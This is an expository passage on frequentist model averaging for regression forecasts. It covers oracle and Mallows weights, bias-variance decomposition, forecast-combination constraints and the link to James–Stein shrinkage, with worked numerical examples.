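# Frequentist weights for combining forecasts: Mallows, jackknife and information-criterion averaging when every model may be wrong

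## Forecasting with several imperfect regression models

Model averaging combines the estimates or forecasts of several models, each with its own weight, instead of selecting a single model. In frequentist averaging, the weights come from the data, and statisticians judge a weighting rule by its expected error over repeated samples. Economists use model averaging to forecast output and inflation, among other things. Most of the theory concerns linear regressions and does not assume that any of them is correct.

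A typical forecaster wants to predict next quarter's inflation using 200 past quarters of data and a dozen possible predictors. Including or excluding each predictor gives 4,096 possible regressions. A forecaster who ranks the predictors in advance can cut this to thirteen: a constant alone, the constant plus the first predictor, and so on up to all twelve. Hansen (2008) ran simulations with this design in *Least-squares forecast averaging*. The $M$ regressions on the forecaster's list are the candidate models.

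### What a regression forecast estimates

Write $y_i$ for the outcome of observation $i$ and $x_i$ for its predictors. The outcome splits into two parts,

$$y_i=\mu_i+e_i,\qquad \mu_i=E(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with those predictor values, and $e_i$ is an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A forecast $f$ of $y_i$ has expected squared error $\sigma^2+(\mu_i-f)^2$. The first term does not depend on $f$, and the second is zero when $f=\mu_i$. The conditional mean is therefore the best forecast under squared error, and in practice forecasters try to estimate it.

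Least squares makes the attempt by choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals (a residual is the outcome minus the fitted value). Stack the $n$ outcomes in a vector $y$, and put the $k_m$ regressors of model $m$, constant included, in the columns of a matrix $X_m$. The fitted values are then

$$\hat\mu_m=P_my,\qquad P_m=X_m(X_m'X_m)^{-1}X_m'.$$

$P_m$ is called the projection matrix, or the "hat" matrix because it turns $y$ into the fitted values $\hat{y}$. These fitted values are the linear combination of the model's regressors that is closest to $y$. If the model has only a constant, every entry of $P_m$ is $1/n$ and every fitted value is the sample mean. The matrix depends only on the regressors, and its diagonal entries add up to $k_m$, the number of estimated coefficients. Much of the later theory uses these two properties.

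A combination multiplies the fit of model $m$ by a weight $w_m$ and adds up: $\hat\mu(w)=\sum_m w_m\hat\mu_m$. Unless stated otherwise the weights are non-negative and sum to one. (Selecting a single model is the special case with one weight equal to one and the rest zero.) The loss of a weight vector is the squared distance between the combined fit and the true conditional means, and the total risk is the expected loss, with the regressors held fixed:

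$$L(w)=\|\hat\mu(w)-\mu\|^2,\qquad R(w)=E\,L(w).$$

Loss is specific to the one sample the forecaster has, and risk is the average loss over all the samples that the same process could have produced. *Least Squares Model Averaging* (Hansen, 2007) uses total loss and total risk, while *Mallows-type model averaging* (Peng, 2026) divides both by $n$, which changes only the units.

This risk measures fit to the observations already in hand, but it is also directly related to forecast error. Hansen's textbook chapter *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging* shows that, for a second set of outcomes at the same predictor values, the expected squared prediction errors add up to $n\sigma^2$ plus the risk. Lowering the risk therefore lowers this total by the same amount.

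### Too few regressors, or too many

For a single model the risk has two components:

$$\|(I-P_m)\mu\|^2+\sigma^2k_m .$$

The first term is squared omitted-variable bias, which comes from the part of the conditional mean that the model's regressors cannot reproduce ($I$ is the identity matrix). The second is estimation variance, to which each coefficient adds $\sigma^2$, whether or not its regressor matters.

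*Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) gives a small example with twenty observations, where $x$ is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and the outcome is $2x^2$ plus noise of variance one. The candidates are the polynomials of degree 0 to 10, which are nested, meaning that each contains all the regressors of the one before it. The straight line is misspecified because no intercept and slope can produce a parabola, and it is under-fitted because it omits the squared term. The tenth-degree polynomial contains the true quadratic but is over-fitted, because its eight unnecessary terms make the curve bend between the data points to fit the noise.

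Averaged over draws of $x$, the line has a squared bias of roughly 6, and estimating its two coefficients adds 2, for a total risk of about 8. The quadratic and the tenth-degree polynomial have no bias, so their risks come only from estimating their coefficients and are about 3 and 11. The tenth-degree polynomial therefore forecasts worse than the line, even though it contains the true model and the line does not.

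The correct model can have higher risk than a simpler, wrong one. If the coefficient on $x^2$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the line's squared bias drops to about 0.4 and its total risk to 2.4, below the quadratic's 3. With twenty observations, including the squared term reduces risk only if its coefficient exceeds about 0.8. With 200 observations the threshold is about 0.24, because the squared bias accumulates over observations while the risk added by estimating another coefficient stays the same.

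Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, made the same point in a dispute with two critics, Ishwaran and Rao, over the purpose of regression. Ishwaran and Rao wanted a method to find exactly which coefficients differ from zero. Hjort and Claeskens answered that in many applications it hardly matters whether a coefficient is 0.01 or zero, and that including its noisy estimate might make predictions worse. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different tasks, and a forecaster's task is to predict well.

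Hansen's chapter considers the general choice between estimating a group of $K$ coefficients without bias and setting them all to zero. On a scale where estimation noise adds $K$ to the error, omitting the coefficients adds $\lambda$, which measures how large their true values are relative to that noise. Omission is therefore better if $\lambda<K$. But $\lambda$ is unknown, and the obvious estimate of it is too high by $K$ on average, because noise makes the estimated coefficients look bigger than they are. After subtracting this excess, the forecaster should keep the group only if the obvious estimate exceeds $2K$. Similar corrections recur throughout the subject because a model looks more accurate than it is when judged on the data used to fit it.

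In Breiman's example one candidate is true, but this would be very unlikely for inflation. Hansen's 2007 set-up therefore gives the conditional mean infinitely many terms, $\mu_i=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\theta_jx_{ji}$, and model $m$ uses the first $k_m$ of them. The remaining terms are its approximation error. If infinitely many coefficients are non-zero, every candidate is misspecified, and adding regressors reduces bias but increases variance.

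### Why selection makes forecasts jump

The usual response to this trade-off is to score each model by an estimate of its prediction error and use the one with the lowest score. Suppose one model scores 100.1 and forecasts inflation of 2%, while another scores 100.3 and forecasts 3%. If the statistical office then revises one old figure and the first score rises to 100.4, the second model is selected and the forecast jumps from 2% to 3%. Averaging the two forecasts with weights that change gradually with the scores would have moved the forecast by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

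Breiman called a procedure unstable if small changes in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. Choosing the best subset of regressors is unstable, since altering a single observation can change the resulting predictor substantially. Ridge regression, which keeps every regressor and shrinks the coefficients, is stable. Breiman compared the model a statistician picks with the best predictor on the same list, which a "crystal ball" would pick. In simulations, the best subset model often predicted better than the best ridge model, but subset selection still lost to ridge because the statistician could not reliably find that model. Breiman's remedy was to repeat the selection many times, adding new noise to the outcomes each time, and average the resulting predictors.

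Selecting a single model also understates uncertainty, because later inference treats the chosen model as though it had generated the data (Steel 2017, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*). Steel allows that selection may be the right strategy for someone who wants to identify the true model and knows it is among the candidates, but few forecasters are in that position.

### From combining forecasts to averaging models

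The idea of keeping the less accurate forecast is older than most of this theory. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, because it uses different variables or assumes a different form of relationship between variables.

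Their optimal weights minimise the error variance of the combination. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the first receives

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}} .$$

Bates and Granger also proposed a simpler rule that ignores the covariance and makes each weight proportional to $1/\hat\sigma_m^2$, the inverse of that forecast's estimated error variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, the two rules give the same weights. For example, uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 2 give weights of two thirds and one third, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.67, compared with 1 for the better forecast.

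Correlation between the forecast errors quickly reduces this gain. At a correlation of 0.8, the same inverse-variance weights give a combined variance of 1.17, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. The optimal rule gives the second forecast a negative weight and lowers the variance only to 0.98. High correlations are also the realistic case. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, found negatively correlated errors in just one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters predicting real GDP in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

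Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, describe extensive comparisons from 1974 and 1983 in which rules that ignore correlations did better than rules that estimate them, because the estimates are so poor. Ignoring the correlations biases the weights but reduces their variance, the same trade-off that arises in estimating regression coefficients.

Granger and Ramanathan (1984) proposed regressing past outcomes on past forecasts and using the coefficients as weights. If the coefficients must sum to one and there is no constant, this gives the optimal Bates–Granger weights. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to drop the restriction and add a constant, which absorbs any bias in the forecasts. Clemen (1986) replied in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* that restrictions can make prediction more efficient, and found small gains from them for forecasts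 of gross national product. Weights that sum to one also keep the combination unbiased when every forecast is unbiased, while unconstrained weights can become arbitrarily large, as Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*.

Both of these methods take the forecasts as given, so they work equally well for a panel of experts, but they need a record of past forecast errors. Model averaging starts from regressions that the forecaster has fitted, so it can use what is known about them, including $P_m$ and $k_m$, and it can use the whole sample both to fit the models and to weight them. Buckland, Burnham and Augustin proposed weights from information criteria in 1997. Peng credits a little-known 1999 study by Blaker with an early use of the Mallows criterion to combine two nested models. Hansen extended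 that idea to many nested models in 2007, and Hansen and Racine introduced jackknife weights in 2012. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) recounts how later work extended the approach to quantile regression, nonlinear models and time-varying weights.

### Two meanings of a weight

In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst assigns a prior probability to each model and a prior distribution to each model's coefficients. Bayes' theorem combines these with the data to give posterior probabilities, which serve as the weights. They measure how credible each model is, given the priors and the assumption that the list contains the true model. Frequentist weights are instead chosen to make the combined forecast accurate, so a model can receive a large weight simply because its errors offset those of another.

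Hansen (2008) calls the Bayesian framework "inherently misspecified" for forecasting, arguing that the truth is more complex than any model on the list. Steel, who favours the Bayesian approach, concedes that its weights are typically quite sensitive to the priors and that larger samples do not fix this. Steel also argues that Bayesian predictions minimise mean squared error averaged over the prior, that computation is easier when there are very many models, and that readers can interpret the resulting probabilities. Hansen's objection is stronger against interpreting the weights as probabilities that each model is true than against using them to combine forecasts. A frequentist can work out the risk of a Bayesian average like that of any other forecast, which is part of what Hjort and Claeskens set out to do.

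All thirteen inflation regressions are approximations, and the forecaster must use the same 200 observations to fit them and to weight them. The problem is to compute $w$ from those data so that the risk is close to the lowest that any permitted weights could achieve with the same thirteen models.

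## Prediction risk and the weights that would minimise it

Someone who knew the true conditional means could calculate the risk of every combination and choose the weights with the lowest risk. Forecasters don't know these means, but the calculation defines the target for data-based weights and shows where the gain from averaging comes from.

### The risk of a combination

Take $M$ nested least-squares models. Hold the regressors fixed, and suppose that the errors are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The combined fit is $P(w)y$, where $P(w)=\sum_m w_mP_m$. Since $y=\mu+e$, the gap between the truth and the fit is

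$$\mu-\hat\mu(w)=(I-P(w))\mu-P(w)e .$$

The first part is bias, which would remain even if the data had no noise. The second is the noise that passes into the fit. The errors have mean zero, so the cross-product disappears when we square this gap and take expectations:

$$R(w)=\|(I-P(w))\mu\|^2+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(P(w)P(w)\big),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Peng, Li and Yang (2023), in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*, give the same formula per observation, and it holds whether or not the models are nested.

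Nesting simplifies both terms. Because the weights sum to one, the bias is a weighted average of the individual models' biases, $\sum_m w_m(I-P_m)\mu$. Squaring it gives one product for each pair of models. A smaller model $l$ cannot fit any part of $\mu$ that a larger model $m$ cannot fit, so $P_lP_m=P_l$ and $(I-P_l)(I-P_m)=I-P_m$. The product for the pair is therefore the squared bias of the larger model, $a_m=\|(I-P_m)\mu\|^2$. For the variance, the pair contributes $\mathrm{tr}(P_lP_m)=k_l$, the number of coefficients in the smaller model, because the noise in the smaller model's fit is also in the larger model's fit.

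Hansen collects these terms in two matrices, $R(w)=w'(A+\sigma^2\Gamma)w$. With three models they are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a_1&a_2&a_3\\a_2&a_2&a_3\\a_3&a_3&a_3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}k_1&k_1&k_1\\k_1&k_2&k_2\\k_1&k_2&k_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries contain each model's squared bias and number of coefficients, and the off-diagonal entries contain what two models have in common. Putting all the weight on model $m$ gives the single-model risk, $a_m+\sigma^2k_m$. Further down the list, the $a$'s fall or stay the same while the $k$'s increase.

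Models that are not nested can have less similar biases. If two positively correlated predictors both raise the outcome and each model omits a different one, the pair's entry in $A$ is negative, so the two biases partly cancel in the average.

### Two models

Let $w$ be the weight on the smaller of two nested models. The risk becomes

$$R(w)=a_2+\sigma^2k_1+w^2(a_1-a_2)+(1-w)^2\sigma^2(k_2-k_1).$$

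The weight has no effect on the first two terms, since both models miss $a_2$ and both estimate the first $k_1$ coefficients. The third term is the extra bias of the smaller model, and the fourth is the extra variance of the larger one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the oracle weight on the smaller model,

$$w_1^*=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{a_1-a_2}{\sigma^2(k_2-k_1)}} .$$

For example, let $\sigma^2=1$. The smaller model has two coefficients and a squared bias of 12, and the larger has six coefficients and a squared bias of 4. Used alone, they have risks of 14 and 10. The smaller model has 8 more squared bias and the larger has 4 more variance, so the oracle weight on the smaller model is $1/(1+8/4)=1/3$. The risk at weight $w$ is $12w^2-8w+10$, which is about 8.67 at $w=1/3$. Compared with using the larger model alone, the combination adds 0.89 of squared bias and removes 2.22 of variance.

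The smaller model is clearly worse, yet it gets a third of the weight. If the larger model has all the weight, moving 1% to the smaller one raises the squared bias by only 0.0008, because the increase is proportional to the square of the weight moved. The same move lowers the variance by 0.08. Some weight on the smaller model therefore always helps, and the oracle weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless the two biases are equal. If they are equal, the extra regressors contribute only noise and the smaller model gets all the weight. Hansen notes that with more models, the oracle still uses at least two unless the first and last have the same bias.

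The gain is largest when the two models are equally good. If the smaller model's squared bias were 8 instead of 12, both models would have a risk of 10, and weighting them equally would reduce the risk to 8. Selection is also least stable in this case.

The gain is smaller when measured by forecast error. With 50 observations, the expected squared errors for a second set of outcomes sum to 60 for the larger model and 58.67 for the oracle combination. The reduction is only about 2% because most of the total is noise that no forecast can remove.

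### Oracle weights are not probabilities

Breiman's parabola shows that a model's oracle weight has little to do with whether the model is true. The quadratic is correct and the straight line is wrong, so the line has zero probability of being true. But with 20 observations and a coefficient of 2 on the squared term, the line's squared bias is about 6 and the quadratic has one extra coefficient to estimate, so the line's oracle weight is about $1/(1+6)$, or one seventh.

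If the coefficient is 0.5, the line is just as wrong, but its oracle weight is about 0.7. The combination then has a risk of about 2.3, compared with 2.4 for the line alone and 3 for the true model alone. With 200 observations, the weight on the line drops to about 0.2, although the true relationship is the same. The weight measures how useful the line is for reducing estimation noise, given the sample size and the other model on the list. In the inflation example, all thirteen regressions are false, so each has zero probability of being true, but their weights still sum to one.

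### Averaging as shrinkage

The two-model formula extends to longer lists if we split the fit into blocks. The first block is the smallest model's fit, and each later block $m$ is what model $m$'s added regressors contribute to the fit, $(P_m-P_{m-1})y$. The blocks are orthogonal, so their squared errors add up. Block $m$ appears in model $m$ and every larger model, so averaging multiplies it by the total weight of those models, $\gamma_m=w_m+w_{m+1}+\dots+w_M$.

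Peng (2023), in *Model averaging*, writes the risk in terms of these cumulative weights:

$$R=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[s_m(1-\gamma_m)^2+v_m\gamma_m^2\big]+a_M .$$

Here $s_m$ is the signal in block $m$, meaning the squared length of the part of $\mu$ that lies in it. From the second block on, it equals the fall in squared bias, $a_{m-1}-a_m$. The noise in the block is $v_m=\sigma^2(k_m-k_{m-1})$, with $k_0=0$. If each $\gamma_m$ could be chosen freely, the best value would be

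$$\gamma_m=\frac{s_m}{s_m+v_m},$$

the signal as a share of signal plus noise. A block that is mostly noise shrinks almost to zero, and one that is mostly signal stays nearly intact. In the example, the second block has a signal of 8 and a noise of 4, so its factor is two thirds, which is the oracle weight on the larger model.

Selecting one model multiplies the early blocks of the fit by one and the later blocks by zero, while averaging also allows values in between. When the regressors are orthogonal, averaging shrinks the individual coefficients in the same way. As Hansen points out, it multiplies each coefficient from the largest model by the total weight of the models that include it. When the regressors are correlated, this simple form still holds for the blocks of the fit but not for the coefficients.

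Whether the in-between values matter depends on how quickly the coefficients decline. Peng and colleagues distinguish coefficients that decline slowly, as a power of their position in the list, from coefficients that decline exponentially. When the decline is slow, the best average can have substantially lower risk than the best single model, even in large samples, but this advantage becomes negligible when the decline is exponential.

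As an example in which the signal falls slowly, let $\sigma^2=1$, let every model add one regressor, and let regressor $j$ carry a signal of $N/j^2$, where $N$ grows in proportion to the sample size. A single model with $m$ regressors has a risk of about $m+N/m$, which is lowest at $m=\sqrt N$, where it equals $2\sqrt N$. The oracle average has a risk of about $1.57\sqrt N$, or 21% less. Many regressors near position $\sqrt N$ have about as much signal as noise, so giving them partial weight is better than keeping them whole or dropping them. When the signal falls exponentially, only a few regressors have signal and noise of similar size.

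### What the weight constraints do

So far the weights have been non-negative with a sum of one. A forecaster could drop either restriction, or both.

For nested models, requiring the weights to sum to one fixes $\gamma_1=1$, so the combination never shrinks the smallest model. By Peng's formulas, this raises the minimum risk by $v_1^2/(s_1+v_1)$ if the other restrictions do not bind. With two coefficients in the smallest model, $\sigma^2=1$ and a signal of 98, the increase is 0.04. A constant alone often has a far larger signal, in which case the restriction adds almost no risk.

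Non-negativity forces the factors to decline, $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots\ge\gamma_M$. This is harmless if the most important regressors come first. To see what happens otherwise, add a model with four coefficients between the two in the example. If its squared bias is 6, the two added blocks have signals of 6 and 2, each with noise 2. The best factors are 0.75 and 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the risk falls to 8.5.

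Suppose the forecaster has put the same regressors in the wrong order, so that the middle model has a squared bias of 10. The best factors become 0.5 and 0.75, which require weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75 and again give a risk of 8.5. The negative weight reduces reliance on the weak block without reducing reliance on the strong block after it. If weights cannot be negative, the forecaster does best by dropping the middle model, which again gives weights of one third and two thirds and a risk of 8.67.

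Here the loss is small, but it can be large. Peng considers long lists in which the signal-to-noise ratio keeps rising from block to block. As the sample grows, the lowest risk with non-negative weights can be many times the lowest risk without that restriction. Such a list is ordered about as badly as possible, and a forecaster with some idea of which predictors matter should be able to avoid it. Hansen and Racine (2012) point out in *Jackknife model averaging* that a poor order also damages selection, because selection chooses from the same list of models.

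### The case for non-negative weights

Hansen and Racine also conclude that negative weights apparently cannot improve a linear regression average. Their argument uses admissibility. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator has a risk at least as low whatever the truth is, and a lower risk for some truths. Cohen showed in 1966 that, with Gaussian errors, a linear estimator $P(w)y$ is admissible only if all the eigenvalues of $P(w)$ lie between 0 and 1.

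For nested models the non-zero eigenvalues are the factors $\gamma_m$, and the block formula shows why the condition is reasonable. A factor of 1.2 gives a block an error of $0.04s_m+1.44v_m$, while a factor of 1 gives it $v_m$, which is lower however strong the signal. Similarly, a factor of −0.2 always gives a larger error than a factor of 0.

Non-negative weights that sum to one always satisfy Cohen's condition. Hansen and Racine claim that nested regression also requires such weights. This is true for two models but not for three or more, because the condition restricts the cumulative weights, so an individual weight can be negative. The weights 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75 have cumulative sums, each taken from one model through to the last, of 1, 0.5 and 0.75. These all lie in the permitted range of 0 to 1, and in that example the weights beat every non-negative choice. Peng's relaxed set contains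 exactly the weights whose cumulative sums lie in this range.

The argument also treats the weights as fixed. Weights computed from $y$ make the combination a nonlinear function of the data, so Cohen's condition for linear estimators no longer applies directly. The condition also does not cover forecasts from a panel of experts, where the Bates–Granger formula can give a negative weight when errors are highly correlated. In practice, the better reason to require non-negative weights is that the constraint limits the damage from badly estimated weights. Zou and colleagues relate this to a 2003 result by Jagannathan and Ma, which shows that imposing non-negativity on variance-minimising weights that sum to one is equivalent to dropping the constraint and reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances. The constraint therefore counteracts the large estimated covariances that produce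 negative weights.

### Constraints when the weights are estimated

Zou and colleagues compare unconstrained weights, weights that sum to one, weights that each lie between 0 and 1, and weights that satisfy both conditions. They consider several ways to estimate the weights, including regressing the outcomes on the candidate forecasts.

Their ranking on bias is as expected. Regression weights with both constraints have at least as much bias as those with either constraint alone, which have at least as much as unconstrained weights. But the derivation relies partly on an approximation, and the result assumes that some combination of the candidates exactly equals the true conditional mean. A forecaster whose models are all misspecified cannot count on that assumption.

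They prove that, taking the candidate forecasts as given, regression weights restricted to sum to one give a combined forecast with no more variance than unrestricted weights. For the other constraints, they derive only upper bounds on the variance. With $S$ candidates, the bound for weights between 0 and 1 is $S$ times the bound for weights that also sum to one. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller variance, so the bounds suggest a ranking of these constraints but do not prove it.

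Uniqueness is simpler. If no candidate forecast is an exact linear combination of the others, there is one best weight vector under each of the four regimes. Two identical forecasts would break this, because any split of weight between them gives the same combination. (Nested oracle weights are unique too, provided that each model adds something to the one before it.)

Weights of exactly zero come mainly from the non-negativity constraint. When the best unconstrained weight on a forecast is negative, the constrained solution often sets it to zero, as it did for the middle model above. In the simulations by Zou and colleagues, non-negativity and a fixed sum together set between 40% and 89% of the regression weights to zero. With no constraint, or with only the sum fixed, almost none were zero.

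Those simulations use 10,000 observations and 42 regressors in sixteen scenarios. The regressors are either independent or correlated, and either normal or heavy-tailed. The candidates use separate groups of regressors or overlapping ones, and half of the scenarios leave two regressors out altogether. The mean squared forecast errors of the regression weights in two of the scenarios with independent regressors show how much the constraints can matter:

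| Constraint on the weights | Normal regressors, separate groups | Heavy-tailed regressors, overlapping groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.02 | 483 |
| Sum to one | 1.06 | 397 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1.02 | 22.6 |
| Both | 6.18 | 28.7 |

In the first scenario the error variance is 1, so a forecast error of 1.02 is almost as low as possible. The conventional constraints, that weights be non-negative and sum to one, do very badly because each candidate explains a different piece of the outcome. Adding these pieces up takes a weight near one on each, but the constraints only allow them to be averaged. Requiring only that the weights sum to one does little harm, probably because a forecast that hardly varies can take the large negative weight needed to bring the sum to one.

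In the second scenario, the unconstrained weights perform very poorly, and requiring weights to be non-negative prevents most of the loss in accuracy. The exact figures may be unreliable because these regressors have infinite variance, so a few extreme observations can dominate the average.

Weights between 0 and 1 with no restriction on their sum beat the conventional pair in all sixteen scenarios, and had the lowest or joint lowest error of the four regimes in fourteen. This result does not carry over to nested models, which all contain the same first block and so need to be averaged rather than added. The weights are also much easier to estimate from a sample of 10,000 than from 200 quarters of inflation, so the results understate the value of restricting them.

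Fixing the sum at one also keeps the outcome itself out of the forecast error. If the weights add up to 0.9, the error includes a tenth of the outcome, so a persistent series such as inflation produces persistent forecast errors, as Diebold pointed out in 1988. Zou and colleagues advise choosing the constraint to suit the purpose. They also propose a way to choose it from the data, by fitting the models on one third of the sample, estimating the weights on another, and keeping the constraint that gives the shortest prediction intervals on the last third. With 200 observations, that would leave fewer than 70 for each step.

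### Why training error picks the largest model

Since the oracle weights depend on the unknown $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, a forecaster needs some substitute for the risk. The obvious candidate is training error, the sum of squared residuals of the combination. For nested models this equals

$$\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2=\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-\gamma_m)^2\|(P_m-P_{m-1})y\|^2+\|(I-P_M)y\|^2,$$

with $P_0=0$. Every term in the sum is smallest when $\gamma_m=1$, and all the factors equal one only when the largest model has all the weight. This happens in every sample, however useless the added regressors are. Relaxing the constraints does not help, because the largest model's fit is already the closest point to $y$ that its regressors can produce. Regressing outcomes on forecasts, as Granger and Ramanathan proposed, therefore needs forecasts made without the outcomes in question. Applied to the fitted values of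 nested models, it simply returns the largest one.

In the two-model example with 50 observations, the expected training error is $12w^2+48$, which is lowest at $w=0$. The risk is $12w^2-8w+10$. Apart from the constants, the two differ only by $-8w$, where $8w$ is twice the error variance times the number of coefficients saved by moving weight to the smaller model. Mallows averaging restores this term, using an estimate of $\sigma^2$.

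## Mallows weights

In 1973 Mallows proposed a way to choose one regression from a list. For each model, add to the squared residuals twice the error variance for every estimated coefficient, then use the model with the lowest total. Hansen applied the same correction to a whole combination. The Mallows criterion for a weight vector is

$$C(w)=\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2+2\sigma^2k(w),\qquad k(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_mk_m,$$

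and the Mallows weights are the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise it. The quantity $k(w)$ is the weighted number of coefficients. A combination with a third of the weight on a model with two coefficients and two thirds on a model with six has $k(w)=4.67$.

### Why each coefficient costs two variances

The residuals of the combination are the errors of the fit plus the noise, $y-\hat\mu(w)=(\mu-\hat\mu(w))+e$. Squaring gives

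$$\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2=L(w)+e'e+2e'(I-P(w))\mu-2e'P(w)e .$$

The first term is the loss the forecaster wants to know, and the second is the same for every $w$. The last two terms come from multiplying the noise by the error of the fit, and their expectations depend on assumptions.

Suppose first that the forecaster fixed $w$ before seeing the outcomes, and that the estimators are linear, so that $P(w)$ depends only on the regressors. (Least squares on a preset list of regressors qualifies, but a model whose regressors were picked by looking at $y$ does not.) The third term is then a fixed vector times errors with mean zero, so its expectation is zero. For the fourth term, suppose also that the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Only the diagonal entries of $P(w)$ then matter, each multiplied by $\sigma^2$, and they add up to $k(w)$. If the variances differed, each diagonal entry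 would have its own multiplier and counting coefficients would no longer be enough, a problem that jackknife weights address. Under equal variances,

$$E\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2=R(w)+n\sigma^2-2\sigma^2k(w).$$

Adding the penalty gives $E\,C(w)=R(w)+n\sigma^2$, so the criterion is an unbiased estimate of the risk plus a constant that does not affect the choice of weights. This result requires the penalty to use the true $\sigma^2$ or an unbiased estimate of it.

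The argument for unbiasedness does not require normal errors, nested models or a true model on the list. Hansen's paper does assume nested models, which matters for its optimality theorem. Wan, Zhang and Zou (2010) objected to that assumption in *Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion*.

The factor of two arises because an irrelevant regressor fits some of the noise, which on average lowers the squared residuals by $\sigma^2$ and also raises the risk by $\sigma^2$. In the running example, the expected squared residuals of the six-coefficient model are therefore 12 lower than its expected squared errors on a second set of outcomes, a difference of two per coefficient.

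Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, express this through degrees of freedom. They define these as the sum over observations of the covariance between each outcome and its fitted value, divided by $\sigma^2$. For a least-squares model, this equals the number of coefficients. Because covariance is linear, a combination with fixed weights has $k(w)$ degrees of freedom, the weighted sum of the models' coefficient counts.

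### Two models and the F statistic

For two nested models, write $RSS_1$ and $RSS_2$ for the sums of squared residuals of the smaller and larger model, and $w$ for the weight on the smaller. The criterion becomes

$$C(w)=RSS_2+w^2(RSS_1-RSS_2)+2\sigma^2\big[k_2-w(k_2-k_1)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and remembering that the weight cannot exceed one, gives

$$\hat w=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sigma^2(k_2-k_1)}{RSS_1-RSS_2}\right\}.$$

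When $\sigma^2$ is estimated from the larger model, the fraction is the inverse of the $F$ statistic for testing whether the added coefficients are all zero. An $F$ of 1 or less puts all the weight on the smaller model, an $F$ of 2 gives it half, and an $F$ of 10 gives it a tenth. Mallows selection moves all the weight from the smaller model to the larger at $F=2$, and a conventional 5% test with four added coefficients and 50 observations does so at about 2.6.

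In the running example, the expected difference in residual sums of squares is $8+4=12$, the smaller model's extra squared bias plus the larger model's extra variance. Substituting 12 for the observed difference in the Mallows formula gives $\hat w=4/12=1/3$, the oracle weight. In general, the expected difference is $a_1-a_2+\sigma^2(k_2-k_1)$, and the same substitution gives the oracle formula.

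The difference in a single sample can be far from this expectation. With normal errors, its standard deviation in the example is 6.3. A difference one standard deviation below the mean gives a weight of 0.70, and one standard deviation above gives 0.22. The weight averages about 0.43, which is more than a third, because a difference below the mean raises the weight by more than a difference equally far above the mean lowers it.

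This variability uses up most of the gain from averaging. If the forecaster knows $\sigma^2$ and the errors are normal, the risks in the example are approximately:

| Method | Total risk |
|---|---:|
| Smaller model | 14.0 |
| Larger model | 10.0 |
| Mallows selection between the two | 11.4 |
| Mallows average | 9.6 |
| Oracle average | 8.7 |

Averaging improves a good deal on selection, but it achieves only about a quarter of the oracle's advantage over simply using the larger model.

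Hansen (2014) showed in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups* that the two-model average is a positive-part James–Stein estimator. James and Stein found in 1961 that shrinking three or more estimated coefficients together can have lower risk than least squares, whatever their true values. When the smaller model has no coefficients, the Mallows average multiplies the larger model's coefficients by $1-\hat w$. The classic James–Stein rule subtracts two from the number of coefficients in the numerator of $\hat w$, so it shrinks a little less. Using that rule in the running example would lower the risk only from 9.6 to 9.5.

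The connection between Mallows averaging and James–Stein estimation was known before Hansen's work. According to Peng, Kneip's 1994 results implied that combining two linear smoothers by a Mallows criterion gives a James–Stein estimator. In *On adaptive combination of regression estimators* (1999), Blaker considered two regression estimators that converge at different rates because one relies on stronger assumptions. He showed that their Mallows combination keeps the optimal rates.

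### What changes when the data choose the weights

The proof of unbiasedness assumed a fixed $w$, but Mallows weights depend on the outcomes. The forecaster picks the $w$ with the lowest estimated risk, and an estimate can be lowest partly by luck, so the minimum value of the criterion is too low on average.

Chen and colleagues derived the exact shortfall for nested models with normal errors and non-negative weights. The same calculation for two models whose weights sum to one gives an expected shortfall of $4\sigma^2$ times the average of $\hat w$, counting $\hat w$ as zero in samples where the smaller model gets all the weight. In a sample with $\hat w=1/3$, the correction would be 1.33, as large as the difference in risk between the larger model and the oracle average. A forecaster should not report the minimised criterion minus $n\sigma^2$ as the risk of the final forecast.

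The weights can still be good even though the minimum of $C(w)$ is too low. Chen and colleagues add a penalty that depends on the largest model in use. Hansen leaves the criterion unchanged and relies on large samples, in which the differences between $C(w)$ and the loss, apart from a constant, become negligible relative to the loss.

### Computing the weights

With more than two models there is usually no simple formula, but the computation is short:

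1. Fit each regression by least squares and put its $n$ residuals in column $m$ of a matrix $\hat E$.
2. Put the coefficient counts $k_1,\dots,k_M$ in a vector $K$.
3. Estimate $\sigma^2$, usually from the largest model.
4. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise $w'\hat E'\hat Ew+2\hat\sigma^2K'w$.
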